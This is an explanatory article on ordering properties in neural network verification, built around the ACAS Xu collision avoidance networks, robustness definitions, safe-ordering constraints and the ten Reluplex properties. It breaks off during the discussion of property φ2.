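# Ordering properties of neural networks: safety conditions on which outputs must outrank others, with the ACAS Xu collision avoidance networks as the example

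## Collision avoidance networks and the properties checked on them

An ordering property is a safety requirement that one output of a neural network rank above another, or that a particular output not rank first, without specifying which answer the network must give. The standard example is ACAS Xu (Airborne Collision Avoidance System Xu), which issues steering advice to unmanned aircraft that risk a collision. In the 2010s, researchers compressed its decision table into a family of small neural networks. Sheikhi and Bak (2023), in *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, describe these networks as among the most widely used benchmarks for tools that prove properties of neural networks.

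### From numbers to scores

A feed-forward neural network is a function that turns one fixed-length list of numbers into another. It works in layers. Each node in a hidden layer (a layer between input and output) takes a weighted sum of the values in the layer before, adds a constant called a bias, and passes the result through a simple non-linear function. In the networks at issue here that function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, write the rule for layer i as

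V_i = ReLU(W_i V_(i−1) + B_i)

where V_(i−1) is the column of values from the previous layer, W_i the matrix of weights and B_i the column of biases. The output layer takes one more weighted sum, without the ReLU. Training is the search for weights and biases that bring the outputs close to known examples. Once training ends they are constants, and the same input always produces the same output. The function as a whole is continuous and consists of flat pieces, with a bend wherever some ReLU switches between passing its input and blocking it.

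When a network chooses among options, each output is the score of one option, and the label of an input is the option with the best score. In ACAS Xu the lowest score is the best, so an input x has label k if y_k < y_j for every other output y_j. Image classifiers and some papers on ACAS Xu use the opposite convention, where the highest score is the best. Either convention works, because the advice depends only on the order of the scores and stays the same if, for example, 100 is added to all of them.

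### The table and the 45 networks

Large commercial aircraft carry a collision avoidance system called TCAS. ACAS X is the family of systems designed to succeed it, and ACAS Xu is the member for unmanned aircraft. Its designers modelled encounters as a Markov decision process, which gives the probabilities of the situations that may follow each action in each situation. They then had a computer calculate the expected penalty for every action in every situation, counting both collisions and needless alerts, rather than writing the avoidance rules by hand. The result is a very large table. The aircraft looks up its current situation and takes the action with the lowest expected penalty.

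The table's size is a practical problem. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), who trained the networks, put the raw table at hundreds of gigabytes. Even after thinning by a factor of 180, it held 600 million numbers (five scores for each of 120 million situations) and took up over 2 GB. Modern hardware can easily hold that much, but certified avionics can't, and certifying new hardware is slow and expensive. Julian and colleagues therefore wanted something that would fit on old equipment, and they estimated that under 120 MB would be small enough.

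Their first attempt was a single network with about 600,000 parameters. It took up 2.4 MB but needed fifty times as long as the table to produce an advisory. So they replaced it with 45 smaller networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory (five values) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, τ (nine values). The other five quantities that describe an encounter are the inputs to each network, and only one network runs at a time. The networks that Katz and colleagues tested have six hidden layers of 50 neurons, while the paper by Julian and colleagues describes a version with 45 neurons per layer. Each tested network has five outputs and 13,305 weights and biases. At four bytes a number, the 45 networks take up about 2.4 MB, consistent with the "less than 3MB" that Katz and colleagues give.

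In many situations the two best scores are close, so a small numerical error can swap them and change the advice. When Julian and colleagues trained the large network to minimise ordinary squared error, its scores were accurate, yet it reproduced the table's turning advisories only 72–74% of the time. They then changed the loss to train for the order of the scores as well as their values. Taking the lowest score as best, the new loss penalised an error more heavily if it raised the right advisory's score or lowered a wrong one's. Agreement on turns rose to 90–94%.

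Every network takes the remaining five quantities as its inputs. The "ownship" is the aircraft that carries the system, and the "intruder" is the other aircraft. The ranges come from Sheikhi and Bak, who take them from the networks' training.

| Input | Unit | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ | feet | distance from ownship to intruder | 0 to 60,760 |
| θ | radians | direction of the intruder, counter-clockwise from the ownship's heading | −π to π |
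| ψ | radians | heading of the intruder, counter-clockwise from the ownship's heading | −π to π |
| v_own | feet per second | speed of the ownship | 100 to 1,200 |
| v_int | feet per second | speed of the intruder | 0 to 1,200 |

A positive θ thus puts the intruder on the left. The outputs are scores for five advisories:

| Output | Advisory | Turn rate |
|---|---|---|
| y0 | clear of conflict (COC) | no turn |
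| y1 | weak left | 1.5 degrees per second |
| y2 | weak right | 1.5 degrees per second |
| y3 | strong left | 3.0 degrees per second |
| y4 | strong right | 3.0 degrees per second |

Papers refer to a single network by two indices, both counted from 1. The first is the position of the previous advisory in the table above, and the second is the position of τ in the list 0, 1, 5, 10, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 seconds. For example, N_2,3 is the network for a previous advisory of weak left and τ = 5 seconds. The controller runs once per second and can switch networks each time. If both aircraft fly at the same altitude, τ stays at zero and the controller uses only five of the 45 networks.

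These networks are research prototypes. Katz and colleagues call them an early prototype, as do Bak and Tran (2022) in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. The standards for the actual system came later, in December 2020, when the American standards body RTCA (2020) published DO-386 and EUROCAE published the European counterpart, *ED-275 Vol. I* (2020). *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) describes the controller from RTCA's working group as a set of lookup tables and the networks as an alternative design. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, likewise treat certified tables as the operational logic and the networks as an approximation to it. None of these papers describes an aircraft that uses the networks in flight.

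It is unclear how closely the networks approximate the tables. Boniol and colleagues compared five of the 45 networks with the tables and found that they agreed in 92 to 99% of states where the table gives COC, but in only 57 to 70% of states where it gives a turn, far below the figures from training. The comparison may be unfair, because the networks seem to have been trained on a different version of the table. Boniol and colleagues have five tables of nearly 90 million states each, while the table used for training had 120 million states in all. The low agreement probably reflects both approximation error and changes to the table, and the published numbers do not show how much each contributes.

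Memory remains a problem. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, report that the latest version of one widely known flight computer has 512 MB, while embedding ACAS Xu takes at least 4 GiB. They too work on compression by neural network, using simplified open-source systems that they call proofs of concept. The old 45 networks are now used mainly as test cases. The software company MathWorks uses them as a worked example for its verification library in *Verify and Deploy Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xu Neural Networks*.

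### Properties, and why simulation cannot settle them

A property of a network consists of a precondition and a postcondition. The precondition is a set of inputs, usually a box with a lower and an upper limit for each of the five input quantities. The postcondition is what must be true of the outputs for every input in that set. The property holds if there is no counterexample, which is an input that lies in the precondition but whose outputs break the postcondition. These properties apply to single runs of the network and do not establish how an aircraft fares over a whole flight.

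The networks did well in simulation, which is the obvious way to look for counterexamples. Julian and colleagues ran their large network through 1.5 million simulated encounters with varied geometry and sensor noise. The estimated probability of a near mid-air collision was 1.27 in 10,000 for the network and 1.55 in 10,000 for the table. In a later run of 10 million encounters, it was 1.45 in 10,000 for the final set of small networks and 1.47 in 10,000 for an updated table.

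Those figures are averages over encounters, so they can look excellent even if the network gives wrong outputs in a small region of inputs. For example, one of the ten ACAS Xu properties that Katz and colleagues set covers an intruder 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost dead ahead, flying fast towards a fast ownship. This box fills about one part in 40 million of the input ranges in the table above, so 1.5 million test inputs scattered evenly over those ranges would most likely all miss it. Real simulations do better, because each encounter feeds the network many inputs and the encounters favour conflicts (more than half of them trigger an alert). But even many tests inside the box would not prove that the network is right throughout it. The lookup table uses the nearest stored entry, so checking every entry covers every input. A network instead computes a new output for each of infinitely many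 inputs, and the function can bend between any two tested inputs. Julian and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own simulations, and Katz and colleagues give it as the reason for trying proof.

A verifier is a program that tries to determine whether a property holds for every input that satisfies the precondition. It searches for an input that satisfies the network's equations, the precondition, and the negation of the postcondition. SAT (satisfiable) means such an input exists, so the property fails, and the verifier reports the input as a counterexample. UNSAT means no such input exists, so the property holds. A verifier can also run out of time and return neither.

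Anyone can check a SAT verdict by running the network once on the reported input. An UNSAT verdict, however, is only as reliable as the verifier that produced it. Reluplex, the verifier that Katz and colleagues built and ran on the ACAS Xu networks, uses floating-point arithmetic for speed. It monitors and corrects for rounding error, but Katz and colleagues say this does not guarantee soundness, so a wrong UNSAT verdict remains possible in principle.

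### Local robustness

A verifier needs a property to work on, and somebody has to write it. For an aircraft this is feasible, since experts can say in feet and radians when a turn is necessary. For a network that recognises cats it is close to hopeless: nobody can write down which lists of pixel values show a cat. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, name the lack of a specification as a key challenge for the field, and point to a kind of property that is desirable for every network and needs no work on the particular system. Its commonest form is local robustness. Write N(x) for the label of input x. The network N is δ-locally robust at a point x0 if, for every input x,

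‖x − x0‖∞ ≤ δ implies N(x) = N(x0)

The expression on the left is the largest change in any single input, so the precondition is a box around x0 that extends δ in each direction. The same δ can be used for inputs measured in feet and in radians because the networks take rescaled inputs. The postcondition is that the label stays the same throughout the box.

Local robustness became the usual property to prove partly because its definition applies to any classifier, whatever the task. It requires only the classifier, a point x0 and a radius for the box around it, since the label is the one the network assigns to x0. The property also addressed a practical problem: researchers had found that changes to an image too small for a person to notice can make a network misclassify it, and local robustness rules this out within the box.

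Reluplex can decide whether an ACAS Xu network gives the same label to every input within a distance δ of a given point. In *Reluplex*, Katz and colleagues tested one of the 45 networks at five arbitrary points, with values of δ from 0.01 to 0.1. At three points, the label stayed the same for every δ up to 0.1. At the other two, it stayed the same at 0.025 but not at 0.05. The longest single proof took about four hours.

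The definition's proponents list two limitations. A proof at one point does not carry over to points that nobody checked. Someone must also choose δ for each point, because the network ought to be very robust deep inside a region where one label is right, while even a tiny δ may be acceptable near the border between two labels. A third limitation is that the label comes from the network itself. If the network wrongly scores COC best at x0 and throughout the box, it is still locally robust there, so the proof shows that the advice is constant but not that it is correct.

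Engineers know enough about aircraft to require more of a network than constant output. One property that Katz and colleagues checked is that COC must not have the best score in the head-on encounter, where the intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the ownship. The ownship has to turn, but the property does not specify a direction or a rate, so any of the four turning advisories satisfies it. A robustness check needs a label, and the property does not determine which of the four an engineer should choose.

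## How an ordering property differs from a fixed label

An engineer can write the head-on rule as a formula without choosing among the four turns. It compares COC with each turn and joins the comparisons with "or" (∨):

y1 < y0 ∨ y2 < y0 ∨ y3 < y0 ∨ y4 < y0

The lowest score is the best, so the formula is true exactly when at least one turn outranks COC. In *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (2021), Leino, Fromherz and colleagues define a general notation for such rules, which they call safe-ordering constraints.

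### Comparisons joined by "and" and "or"

A safe-ordering constraint is a pair ⟨P, Q⟩ of a precondition and a postcondition. The postcondition follows a short grammar:

- comparison: q := y_i < y_j
- postcondition: Q := q, or Q ∧ Q, or Q ∨ Q

A postcondition Q is either a single comparison between two outputs or several comparisons joined by "and" (∧) and "or" (∨), nested to any depth. The precondition P can be any decidable proposition about the input, meaning that some procedure can always determine whether a given input satisfies it. A network f satisfies the constraint at an input x if P(x) implies Q(f(x)), so it satisfies the constraint at every input where P is false.

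A precondition can depend on the network's output instead of a box of inputs. Leino and colleagues also write constraints for CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, grouped into 20 superclasses of five. Here the precondition is that the network's predicted label belongs to a particular superclass, so checking it requires running the network. The postcondition is that all five members of that superclass outrank the other 95 classes, which means that all 475 pairwise comparisons must hold. An ordinary trained network broke these constraints on about 98% of its inputs. A network can easily pick the right class and still rank a class from another superclass among its top five.

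The grammar has no equals sign because Leino and colleagues assume that no two outputs have the same value. They consider this realistic in nearly all practical settings and suggest breaking any tie with a small arbitrary change to the scores. The grammar also doesn't need the word "not", because a comparison can be negated by swapping its two sides. Without ties, "y1 does not outrank y0" means the same as "y0 outranks y1".

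The grammar also has no constants, so it cannot express a rule such as "the score of COC is at most 1500". One of the ten ACAS Xu properties has this form, and the other nine fit the grammar. Leino and colleagues give two reasons for omitting constants. First, networks are approximations, and training does not usually calibrate their scores to a particular scale, so the exact values often mean less than their order. Second, multiplying all the scores by the same positive number does not change any label. This argument is convincing for an image classifier but weaker for ACAS Xu, where the scores approximate the expected penalties in the lookup table, so a limit of 1500 has some meaning.

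Every comparison in a postcondition uses outputs from a single run of the network. Local robustness around a chosen point can be written this way, because one run at that point gives the label, and the postcondition then requires that label to win. But the grammar cannot express the requirement that *any* two inputs within some distance of each other get the same label, since that compares two runs. That requirement would be unreasonable anyway, because it fails wherever there is a legitimate border between two labels.

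The grammar also allows rules that contradict each other. Leino and colleagues give the example of y0 < y1 for all x ≤ 0.5 and y1 < y0 for all x ≥ 0.5. Each rule is sensible by itself, but no network can satisfy both at x = 0.5.

### Four kinds of requirement

The ordering rules written for ACAS Xu use four kinds of postcondition. In the table, k is a named output and S is a set of permitted outputs. Five scores without ties have 120 possible orders, and the last column shows how many of them each postcondition allows. The count in the third row assumes that S contains two outputs.

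| Requirement | Postcondition | Example | Orders allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| k must win | y_k < y_j for every j ≠ k | strong right is best | 24 |
| k must not win | y_j < y_k for at least one j ≠ k | COC is not best | 96 |
| the winner must lie in S | for at least one i in S, y_i < y_j for every j outside S | COC or weak left is best | 48 |
| k must not come last | y_k < y_j for at least one j ≠ k | COC is not worst | 96 |

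"COC is best" and "COC is not worst" use the same four comparisons. The first joins them with "and", which allows 24 orders of the outputs, while the second joins them with "or", which allows 96.

Written out, the rule that COC or weak left must be best is

(y0 < y2 ∧ y0 < y3 ∧ y0 < y4) ∨ (y1 < y2 ∧ y1 < y3 ∧ y1 < y4)

y0 and y1 are not compared with each other, because either may win. A permitted set with one member gives a fixed-label property, and a permitted set with every output except k gives "k must not win". All three requirements depend only on which output is best. "COC is not worst" instead depends on which output is worst, and the label does not reveal that.

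These distinctions exist only when a network has at least three outputs. Leino and colleagues also experimented with a network that predicts whether two vehicles on curved paths will collide, and its only outputs are "collision" and "no collision". Forbidding one output from ranking first is the same as requiring the other to rank first, so every rule reduces to a single comparison. The 500 properties for that network required local robustness around 500 inputs, and each had a single comparison as its postcondition.

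### Excluding one label near a point

Research on attacks has its own version of "k must not win". Some attackers accept any wrong label, while others want a particular one. *DeepSafe* (Gopinath, Katz and colleagues, 2017) introduced a guarantee against the second kind of attack, called targeted robustness, which means that the network does not assign the target label to any input in a given region. For example, a car's camera that reads traffic lights must never read a green light as red, but its designers may tolerate it reading green as yellow.

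"COC is not best" is therefore targeted robustness with COC as the target, but the input region is chosen differently. In the ACAS Xu property, an engineer defines the region by describing a situation in feet and radians, whereas targeted robustness usually uses the region around an input whose label is known.

Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, define ordinary and targeted robustness side by side, and a slip in one of the formulas happens to show exactly how the two differ. With the lowest score as best, their formula for ordinary robustness on a region η reads:

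for every x in η there is a label l such that, for every j, y_l ≤ y_j

Every network satisfies this, because every input has some best output. The formula allows l to change from one input to the next. The explanation that follows it has the intended version, in which "there is a label l" comes *before* "for every x", so that one label must be best across the whole region. For a target k the survey has:

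for every x in η there is a label l such that y_l < y_k

A disjunctive property requires that, at every input, some output outranks output k. The witness (the comparison that makes the postcondition true) can vary with the input, whereas a fixed-label property specifies one winner in advance for all inputs.

DeepSafe looks for regions where a network ought to be consistent. It groups inputs with known labels into clusters and keeps splitting any cluster that contains more than one label. Each finished cluster has a centre, a label l and a radius, for which Gopinath and colleagues take the average distance from the centre rather than the largest, since labels near the edge are less certain. For each other label k, DeepSafe then runs the verifier Reluplex to search the region for an input with

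y_k ≤ y_l

If no such input exists (an UNSAT verdict), l outranks k throughout the region, so k is never best and targeted robustness is proved. But this check is stricter than the definition of targeted robustness, so a SAT verdict does not refute robustness. Suppose that at some input near a green light, yellow scores best, red second and green third. Red outranks green, so the search can return this input, although the network does not read the light as red. Gopinath and colleagues note that an input found this way need not have the target as its label. In the terms of the grammar, they replace "at least one output outranks k" with one comparison chosen in advance.

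The method was tested on one ACAS Xu network, with about 2.7 million labelled inputs that formed some 7,100 clusters of more than one input. Reluplex ran for up to 12 hours on each of the 40 densest clusters. In 18 clusters it excluded every wrong label, which proves that the label is constant on the region checked. In nine it excluded some wrong labels but ran out of time on the others, and in three it reached no result. In six it found an input where another advisory outranked the cluster's label. The paper does not account for the other four clusters. The nine partial results are the best argument here for targeted robustness, because an all-or-nothing check would have recorded them as failures. If COC is among the excluded labels, a partial result is enough to verify a rule against COC on that region.

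In *Relaxing Local Robustness*, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) loosen the definition in another way. They argue that a constant label is not always a natural goal, since a photograph may show two kinds of subject and a leopard is easy to mistake for a jaguar. Their "affinity robustness" allows the label to change near a point x if, for some k, the k best outputs stay the same, in any order, and all belong to one permitted group. If the four turns form a permitted group, weak left and weak right may swap places near x as long as they remain the top two.

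Affinity robustness is close to "COC is not best" but not equivalent to it. Suppose COC is never best in a region, but weak left is best at one input and weak right at another, with COC second at both. No set of top outputs consisting only of turns stays the same across the region, so affinity robustness fails. It can also hold where the rule fails. Leino and Fredrikson typically assume that every label, and so COC, belongs to at least one group, which means a region where COC is best everywhere counts as robust. Like ordinary robustness, their definition limits how the output changes around x but does not forbid any particular output.

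### The shape of the safe set

The scores from a network with five outputs can be treated as the coordinates of a point in five-dimensional space. The points where y1 < y0 all lie on one side of the surface y1 = y0 and form a half-space. A point satisfies several comparisons joined with "and" if it lies in all of their half-spaces, and several joined with "or" if it lies in at least one.

A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Half-spaces are convex, and so is any intersection of them, including the safe set of a fixed-label property. In Huang and colleagues' geometric statement of robustness, a network is robust on a region if all its outputs there lie in the safe set of a single label. The safe set of "COC is not best" is a union of four half-spaces, and such unions are generally not convex.

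A two-dimensional plot of three outputs is enough to show how an ordering property differs from a fixed label. The outputs are COC, left and right, with scores y0, y1 and y2. Their order depends only on the differences between these scores, so the horizontal axis shows y1 − y0 and the vertical axis shows y2 − y0. Left outranks COC in the left half of the plot, and right outranks COC in the lower half.

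COC is best in the upper right quarter, where both margins are positive. The safe set of "COC is not best" is the other three quarters of the sheet, which form an L. The safe set of "left is best" is a wedge to the left of the vertical axis and above the diagonal where left and right tie. The safe set of "right is best" is a matching wedge below the horizontal axis and below the diagonal. The two wedges together fill the L and meet along the diagonal in the lower left quarter, where both turns outrank COC. The safe set of "COC is not worst" excludes the lower left quarter instead of the upper right.

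The average of two safe points in the L can be unsafe. At one safe point, COC scores 50, left 40 and right 80, so left is best and the margins are (−10, 30). At another, COC scores 50, left 80 and right 40, so the margins are (30, −10). The point halfway between them has scores of COC 50, left 60 and right 60, so its margins are (10, 10), which is in the forbidden quarter.

This could matter in practice. According to Leino and colleagues, the sensor readings in ACAS Xu are imperfect, so the system weights the scores for each possible situation by its probability, adds them up, and chooses the advisory with the best total. They mention this to show that the order below the top place matters. But if the two points above were equally likely positions of the intruder, the system would choose COC, even though the network does not score COC best at either. If a single comparison holds in every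 possible situation, it also holds for the totals, and the same is true of comparisons joined by "and". A disjunction might not hold for the totals unless the same comparison is true each time. For a system that averages like this, proving "COC is not best" at every input would therefore not rule out COC as the final advice.

The unsafe set for "COC is not best" is convex because it is the set of outputs where COC is best. If the property instead permits two of the five advisories, neither the safe set nor the unsafe set is convex. Suppose COC or weak left must be best. One safe output scores COC at 0, weak left at 10 and the rest at 4, and another scores COC at 10, weak left at 0 and the rest at 4. Their average is unsafe, since it puts COC and weak left at 5, behind the other three advisories at 4. The unsafe set, where one of those three is best, is not convex either, because the average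 of two unsafe outputs can be safe.

### Where robustness and the ordering rule come apart

A network that scores COC best for every input is locally robust everywhere, but it violates the property "COC is not best" at every input the property covers.

The reverse case is a network that turns left in one part of the head-on region and right in the rest. COC is never the network's advisory, so the rule holds throughout the region. But the network is not robust near the border between the two turns, because even a tiny box around a point close enough to the border contains inputs with both labels. When an intruder is almost dead ahead, a small change in its direction can reasonably change the side on which to pass it.

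The network's scores are continuous, which restricts how such a change can happen. On the sheet with three outputs, only left outranks COC in the upper left quarter, and only right does in the lower right. An unbroken path between these quarters has to pass through the lower left quarter or touch the forbidden upper right quarter. So if a network changes from left to right without COC ever being best or tied for best, *both* turns must outrank COC for some inputs in between.

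There is one situation in which robustness does imply the rule. Let the region be a ball around a point x0 (a box, when one measures distance by the largest change in any input), and let the label at x0 be some turn k. If the network is robust on the ball, k is best at every input in it, so y_k < y_0 holds everywhere and COC is never best. The requirements then form a scale of decreasing strength:

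1. Robustness: y_k < y_j for every j ≠ k, with the same k at every input.
2. The DeepSafe check with COC as the target: y_k < y_0, with the same k at every input.
3. "COC is not best": y_j < y_0 for at least one j, which may differ between inputs.

A network that satisfies the condition on one line also satisfies those below it, but not necessarily those above. Robustness requires k to outrank the three other turns as well as COC. The ordering property does not rank the turns against each other.

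Covering a large region with small balls and proving each one robust can prove the rule only if the network gives the same turn throughout the region. When finitely many balls cover a connected region, any two of them are linked by a chain of balls in which each shares at least one input with the next. Robust balls that share an input must have the same label, so every ball in the cover must have the same label. If the network changes from left to right anywhere in the region, at least one ball will fail the robustness test, however small the balls are.

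"COC is not worst" differs from robustness in another respect, as an example from Leino and colleagues shows. Converted to the convention in which the lowest score is best, the scores are:

| COC | weak left | weak right | strong left | strong right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 100 | 700 | 860 | 500 |

Suppose that weak left is the correct advisory and the network gives it by a wide margin. The network is accurate at this input, but it violates "COC is not worst", a property written for a distant and much slower intruder, because COC has the highest, and therefore worst, of the five scores. Lowering COC's score from 900 to 850 would satisfy the property without changing the advice. Proving the network robust at this input would not establish the property, since weak left can stay best throughout a box of inputs around this one while COC stays worst.

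A correct label is enough to satisfy the other three kinds of requirement, as long as the rule permits that label. For example, if the right answer to a head-on encounter is a turn and the network gives that turn, COC cannot be best. Checking "COC is not worst" requires looking at the rest of the ranking.

### Why experts leave the choice open

Engineers can describe an encounter to within a few hundredths of a radian, yet they do not specify the correct turn. Leino and colleagues observe that many expert specifications are under-constrained in this way, stating what a classifier should not do but not what it should do. In their account, the choice among the remaining advisories has to come from the labelled training examples, which for ACAS Xu come from the lookup table. Engineers would not need the table if they could write down the right turn for every input. They can still recognise some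 wrong advisories without it, such as telling an aircraft flying straight at another that all is clear.

Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, similarly argue that designers of neural controllers in general want to exclude unsafe actions without prescribing the controller's behaviour in every scenario. Their example is the rule against COC when the intruder is dangerously close. They also think such rules are natural for controllers because the inputs are physical quantities, so the preconditions need not refer to any particular data point.

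A stricter property could also be wrong. If it required strong left throughout the head-on region, a network that correctly advised a right turn in part of that region would violate it, and training the network to satisfy it would make its advice worse.

This freedom also means that an ordering property can miss errors. A network that always turns towards the intruder satisfies "COC is not best" just as well as one that turns away. Gopinath and colleagues illustrate four misclassifications from the clusters where DeepSafe found label changes. In three of them the network confused strong left with strong right, and in the fourth it advised strong right where COC was correct. A rule against COC would have caught none of these. The experts they consulted agreed that the errors were valid but described them as small-range or border cases of little interest. This is some evidence that the people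 who design the system are often not worried by label changes near a border, even though these always count as robustness failures. Confusing left and right over a wide area would be much more worrying. Checking that the network picks the correct turn requires a separate accuracy test against labelled examples.

Katz and colleagues tested an ACAS Xu network for robustness at five points. The tests required no knowledge of aircraft, which also makes their results hard to interpret. Reluplex found a change of label near two of the points, but the published results do not give the labels. A change from strong left to weak left may be harmless, while a change from a turn to COC may not be. A counterexample to "COC is not best" is easier to judge, because the network's advice is to do nothing when an aircraft is straight ahead. An engineer can see that this is wrong without knowing which turn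 would have been right.

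## The ten ACAS Xu properties

The appendix to *Reluplex* defines ten properties for the ACAS Xu networks, numbered φ1 to φ10. Katz and colleagues designed them to check that the networks do not advise needless turns, that regions where one kind of advice is right contain no stray inconsistent advice, and that the networks do not advise strong turns when the aircraft are a long time from losing vertical separation.

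In the table, distances are in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second. An input without a stated bound can take any value in its range.

| | Situation | Input bounds | Networks | Postcondition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ1 | Intruder distant and much slower than the ownship | ρ ≥ 55,947.691; v_own ≥ 1,145; v_int ≤ 60 | all 45 | y0 ≤ 1500 |
| φ2 | As φ1 | As φ1 | the 36 whose previous advisory is a turn | y0 < y1 ∨ y0 < y2 ∨ y0 < y3 ∨ y0 < y4 |
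| φ3 | Intruder straight ahead, flying towards the ownship | 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800; −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06; ψ ≥ 3.10; v_own ≥ 980; v_int ≥ 960 | 42: all but N_1,7, N_1,8 and N_1,9 | y1 < y0 ∨ y2 < y0 ∨ y3 < y0 ∨ y4 < y0 |
| φ4 | Intruder straight ahead, flying away but slower than the ownship | 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800; −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06; ψ = 0; v_own ≥ 1,000; 700 ≤ v_int ≤ 800 | the same 42 | as φ3 |
| φ5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left | 250 ≤ ρ ≤ 400; 0.2 ≤ θ ≤ 0.4; −π ≤ ψ ≤ −π + 0.005; 100 ≤ v_own ≤ 400; 0 ≤ v_int ≤ 400 | N_1,1 | y4 < y_j for every j ≠ 4 |
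| φ6 | Intruder far away | 12,000 ≤ ρ ≤ 62,000; 0.7 ≤ θ ≤ π or −π ≤ θ ≤ −0.7; −π ≤ ψ ≤ −π + 0.005 | N_1,1 | y0 < y_j for every j ≠ 0 |
| φ7 | Large vertical separation | none (the whole input range) | N_1,9 | (y0 < y3 ∧ y0 < y4) ∨ (y1 < y3 ∧ y1 < y4) ∨ (y2 < y3 ∧ y2 < y4) |
| φ8 | Large vertical separation, previous advisory weak left | −π ≤ θ ≤ −0.75π; −0.1 ≤ ψ ≤ 0.1; v_own ≥ 600; v_int ≥ 600 | N_2,9 | (y0 < y2 ∧ y0 < y3 ∧ y0 < y4) ∨ (y1 < y2 ∧ y1 < y3 ∧ y1 < y4) |
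| φ9 | Intruder nearby, previous advisory weak right | 2,000 ≤ ρ ≤ 7,000; −0.4 ≤ θ ≤ −0.14; −π ≤ ψ ≤ −π + 0.01; 100 ≤ v_own ≤ 150; 0 ≤ v_int ≤ 150 | N_3,3 | y3 < y_j for every j ≠ 3 |
| φ10 | Intruder far away, previous advisory strong left | 36,000 ≤ ρ ≤ 60,760; 0.7 ≤ θ ≤ π; −π ≤ ψ ≤ −π + 0.01; v_own ≥ 900; v_int ≥ 600 | N_4,5 | y0 < y_j for every j ≠ 0 |

φ1 limits a single score. φ5, φ6, φ9 and φ10 are fixed-label properties, and φ2, φ3, φ4, φ7 and φ8 have disjunctive postconditions.

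Most of the checks involve disjunctive properties, because three of them apply to nearly every network. Checking all ten properties means testing 171 property-network pairs. Of these, 122 involve a disjunctive property, 45 involve φ1, and only four involve a fixed label. The disjunctive properties probably apply so widely because a condition such as "COC is not best" can be right whatever the previous advisory was, while a rule that names one turn would be hard to defend across 42 networks.

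### A limit on one score, and four fixed labels

φ1 and φ2 have the same precondition. The intruder is more than ten miles away and flies at no more than 41 miles per hour, while the ownship flies at 780 miles per hour or faster. The odd figure of 55,947.691 feet probably comes from converting a round number on the networks' rescaled inputs back into feet.

φ1 requires COC to score at most 1500 in this situation. The score stands for an expected penalty, so the rule prevents the network from treating "no manoeuvre" as very costly when the intruder is far off. It does not restrict the advice. COC could score 1400 and be the worst of the five, which satisfies φ1, or score 1600 and be the best, which violates it. The published definition gives no reason for choosing 1500.

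The four fixed-label properties cover situations where one answer is clearly right. In φ5 the intruder is a few hundred feet ahead and slightly to the left, flying in the opposite direction, and the network must advise strong right. φ9 is similar, but the intruder is ahead on the right and the network must advise strong left. The previous advisory in φ9 was weak right, so the property also checks that the network can reverse the turn. φ6 and φ10 guard against needless alerts by requiring COC when the intruder is far away and well off the own aircraft's heading.

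φ6 contains an "or" too, but in the precondition. The intruder must be at least 0.7 radians (40 degrees) off the nose, on either side, which gives two boxes of inputs:

- A: 0.7 ≤ θ ≤ π
- B: −π ≤ θ ≤ −0.7

The boxes meet directly behind the ownship, where π and −π are the same direction. Together they form one unbroken arc, and the "or" appears only because the scale for θ starts and ends there. It causes no difficulty, since

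(A ∨ B) → Q is equivalent to (A → Q) ∧ (B → Q)

A verifier can therefore check the two boxes separately, and φ6 holds if both checks succeed.

An "or" in the postcondition does not split like this, because the witness can change from one part of the box to another.

The descriptions in words are often broader than the bounds. Katz and colleagues describe φ6 as a rule for an intruder that is "sufficiently far away", but its bounds also require the intruder to fly almost exactly opposite to the ownship, to within 0.3 degrees. The bounds also extend to a distance of 62,000 feet, slightly beyond the 60,760 feet covered in the networks' training. φ3 requires ψ ≥ 3.10, which covers headings up to 2.4 degrees from directly opposite, but only on one side. An intruder with ψ = −3.12 is also within 2.4 degrees of directly opposite but falls outside the bounds. φ4 fixes ψ at zero, so it excludes an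 intruder whose heading differs from the ownship's by even a thousandth of a radian. A proof of a property applies only to inputs within its bounds, not to these neighbouring cases.

### What the five disjunctive properties protect against

**Under φ3 and φ4, COC must not be the best advisory.** These properties forbid the network from telling an aircraft that all is clear when another is straight ahead. φ3 covers the head-on case, in which the aircraft close at 1,940 to 2,400 feet per second from at most 1,800 feet and so meet in less than a second. Even a strong turn, at 3 degrees per second, moves the ownship only about 20 feet sideways in that time. φ3 is best understood as a check for an obvious mistake, because advice first given this late would not help much. φ4 covers the overtaking case, in which the ownship closes at 200 to 500 feet per second and has three to nine seconds before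 the aircraft meet.

Both properties exclude N_1,7, N_1,8 and N_1,9. In these three networks, the previous advisory was COC and the aircraft are at least 60 seconds from losing vertical separation. COC may well be the right advice there, since the aircraft will pass each other at different altitudes. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks* checks φ1 to φ4 on all 45 networks, following the Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), and finds φ3 and φ4 violated on exactly those three. Katz and colleagues do not explain the exclusion, so it is unclear whether they ruled the three networks out in advance or after seeing them fail. Either way, the list of networks is part of the property, and someone who reads that φ3 "fails on three networks" could easily mistake a deliberate exception for a defect.

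**φ2: COC must not be worst.** When the intruder is very distant and slow, doing nothing should not look like the worst option available. Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues (2021), in *SpecRepair*, write the postcondition in a compact form that also permits a tie:

y0 ≤ max(y1, y2, y3, y4)

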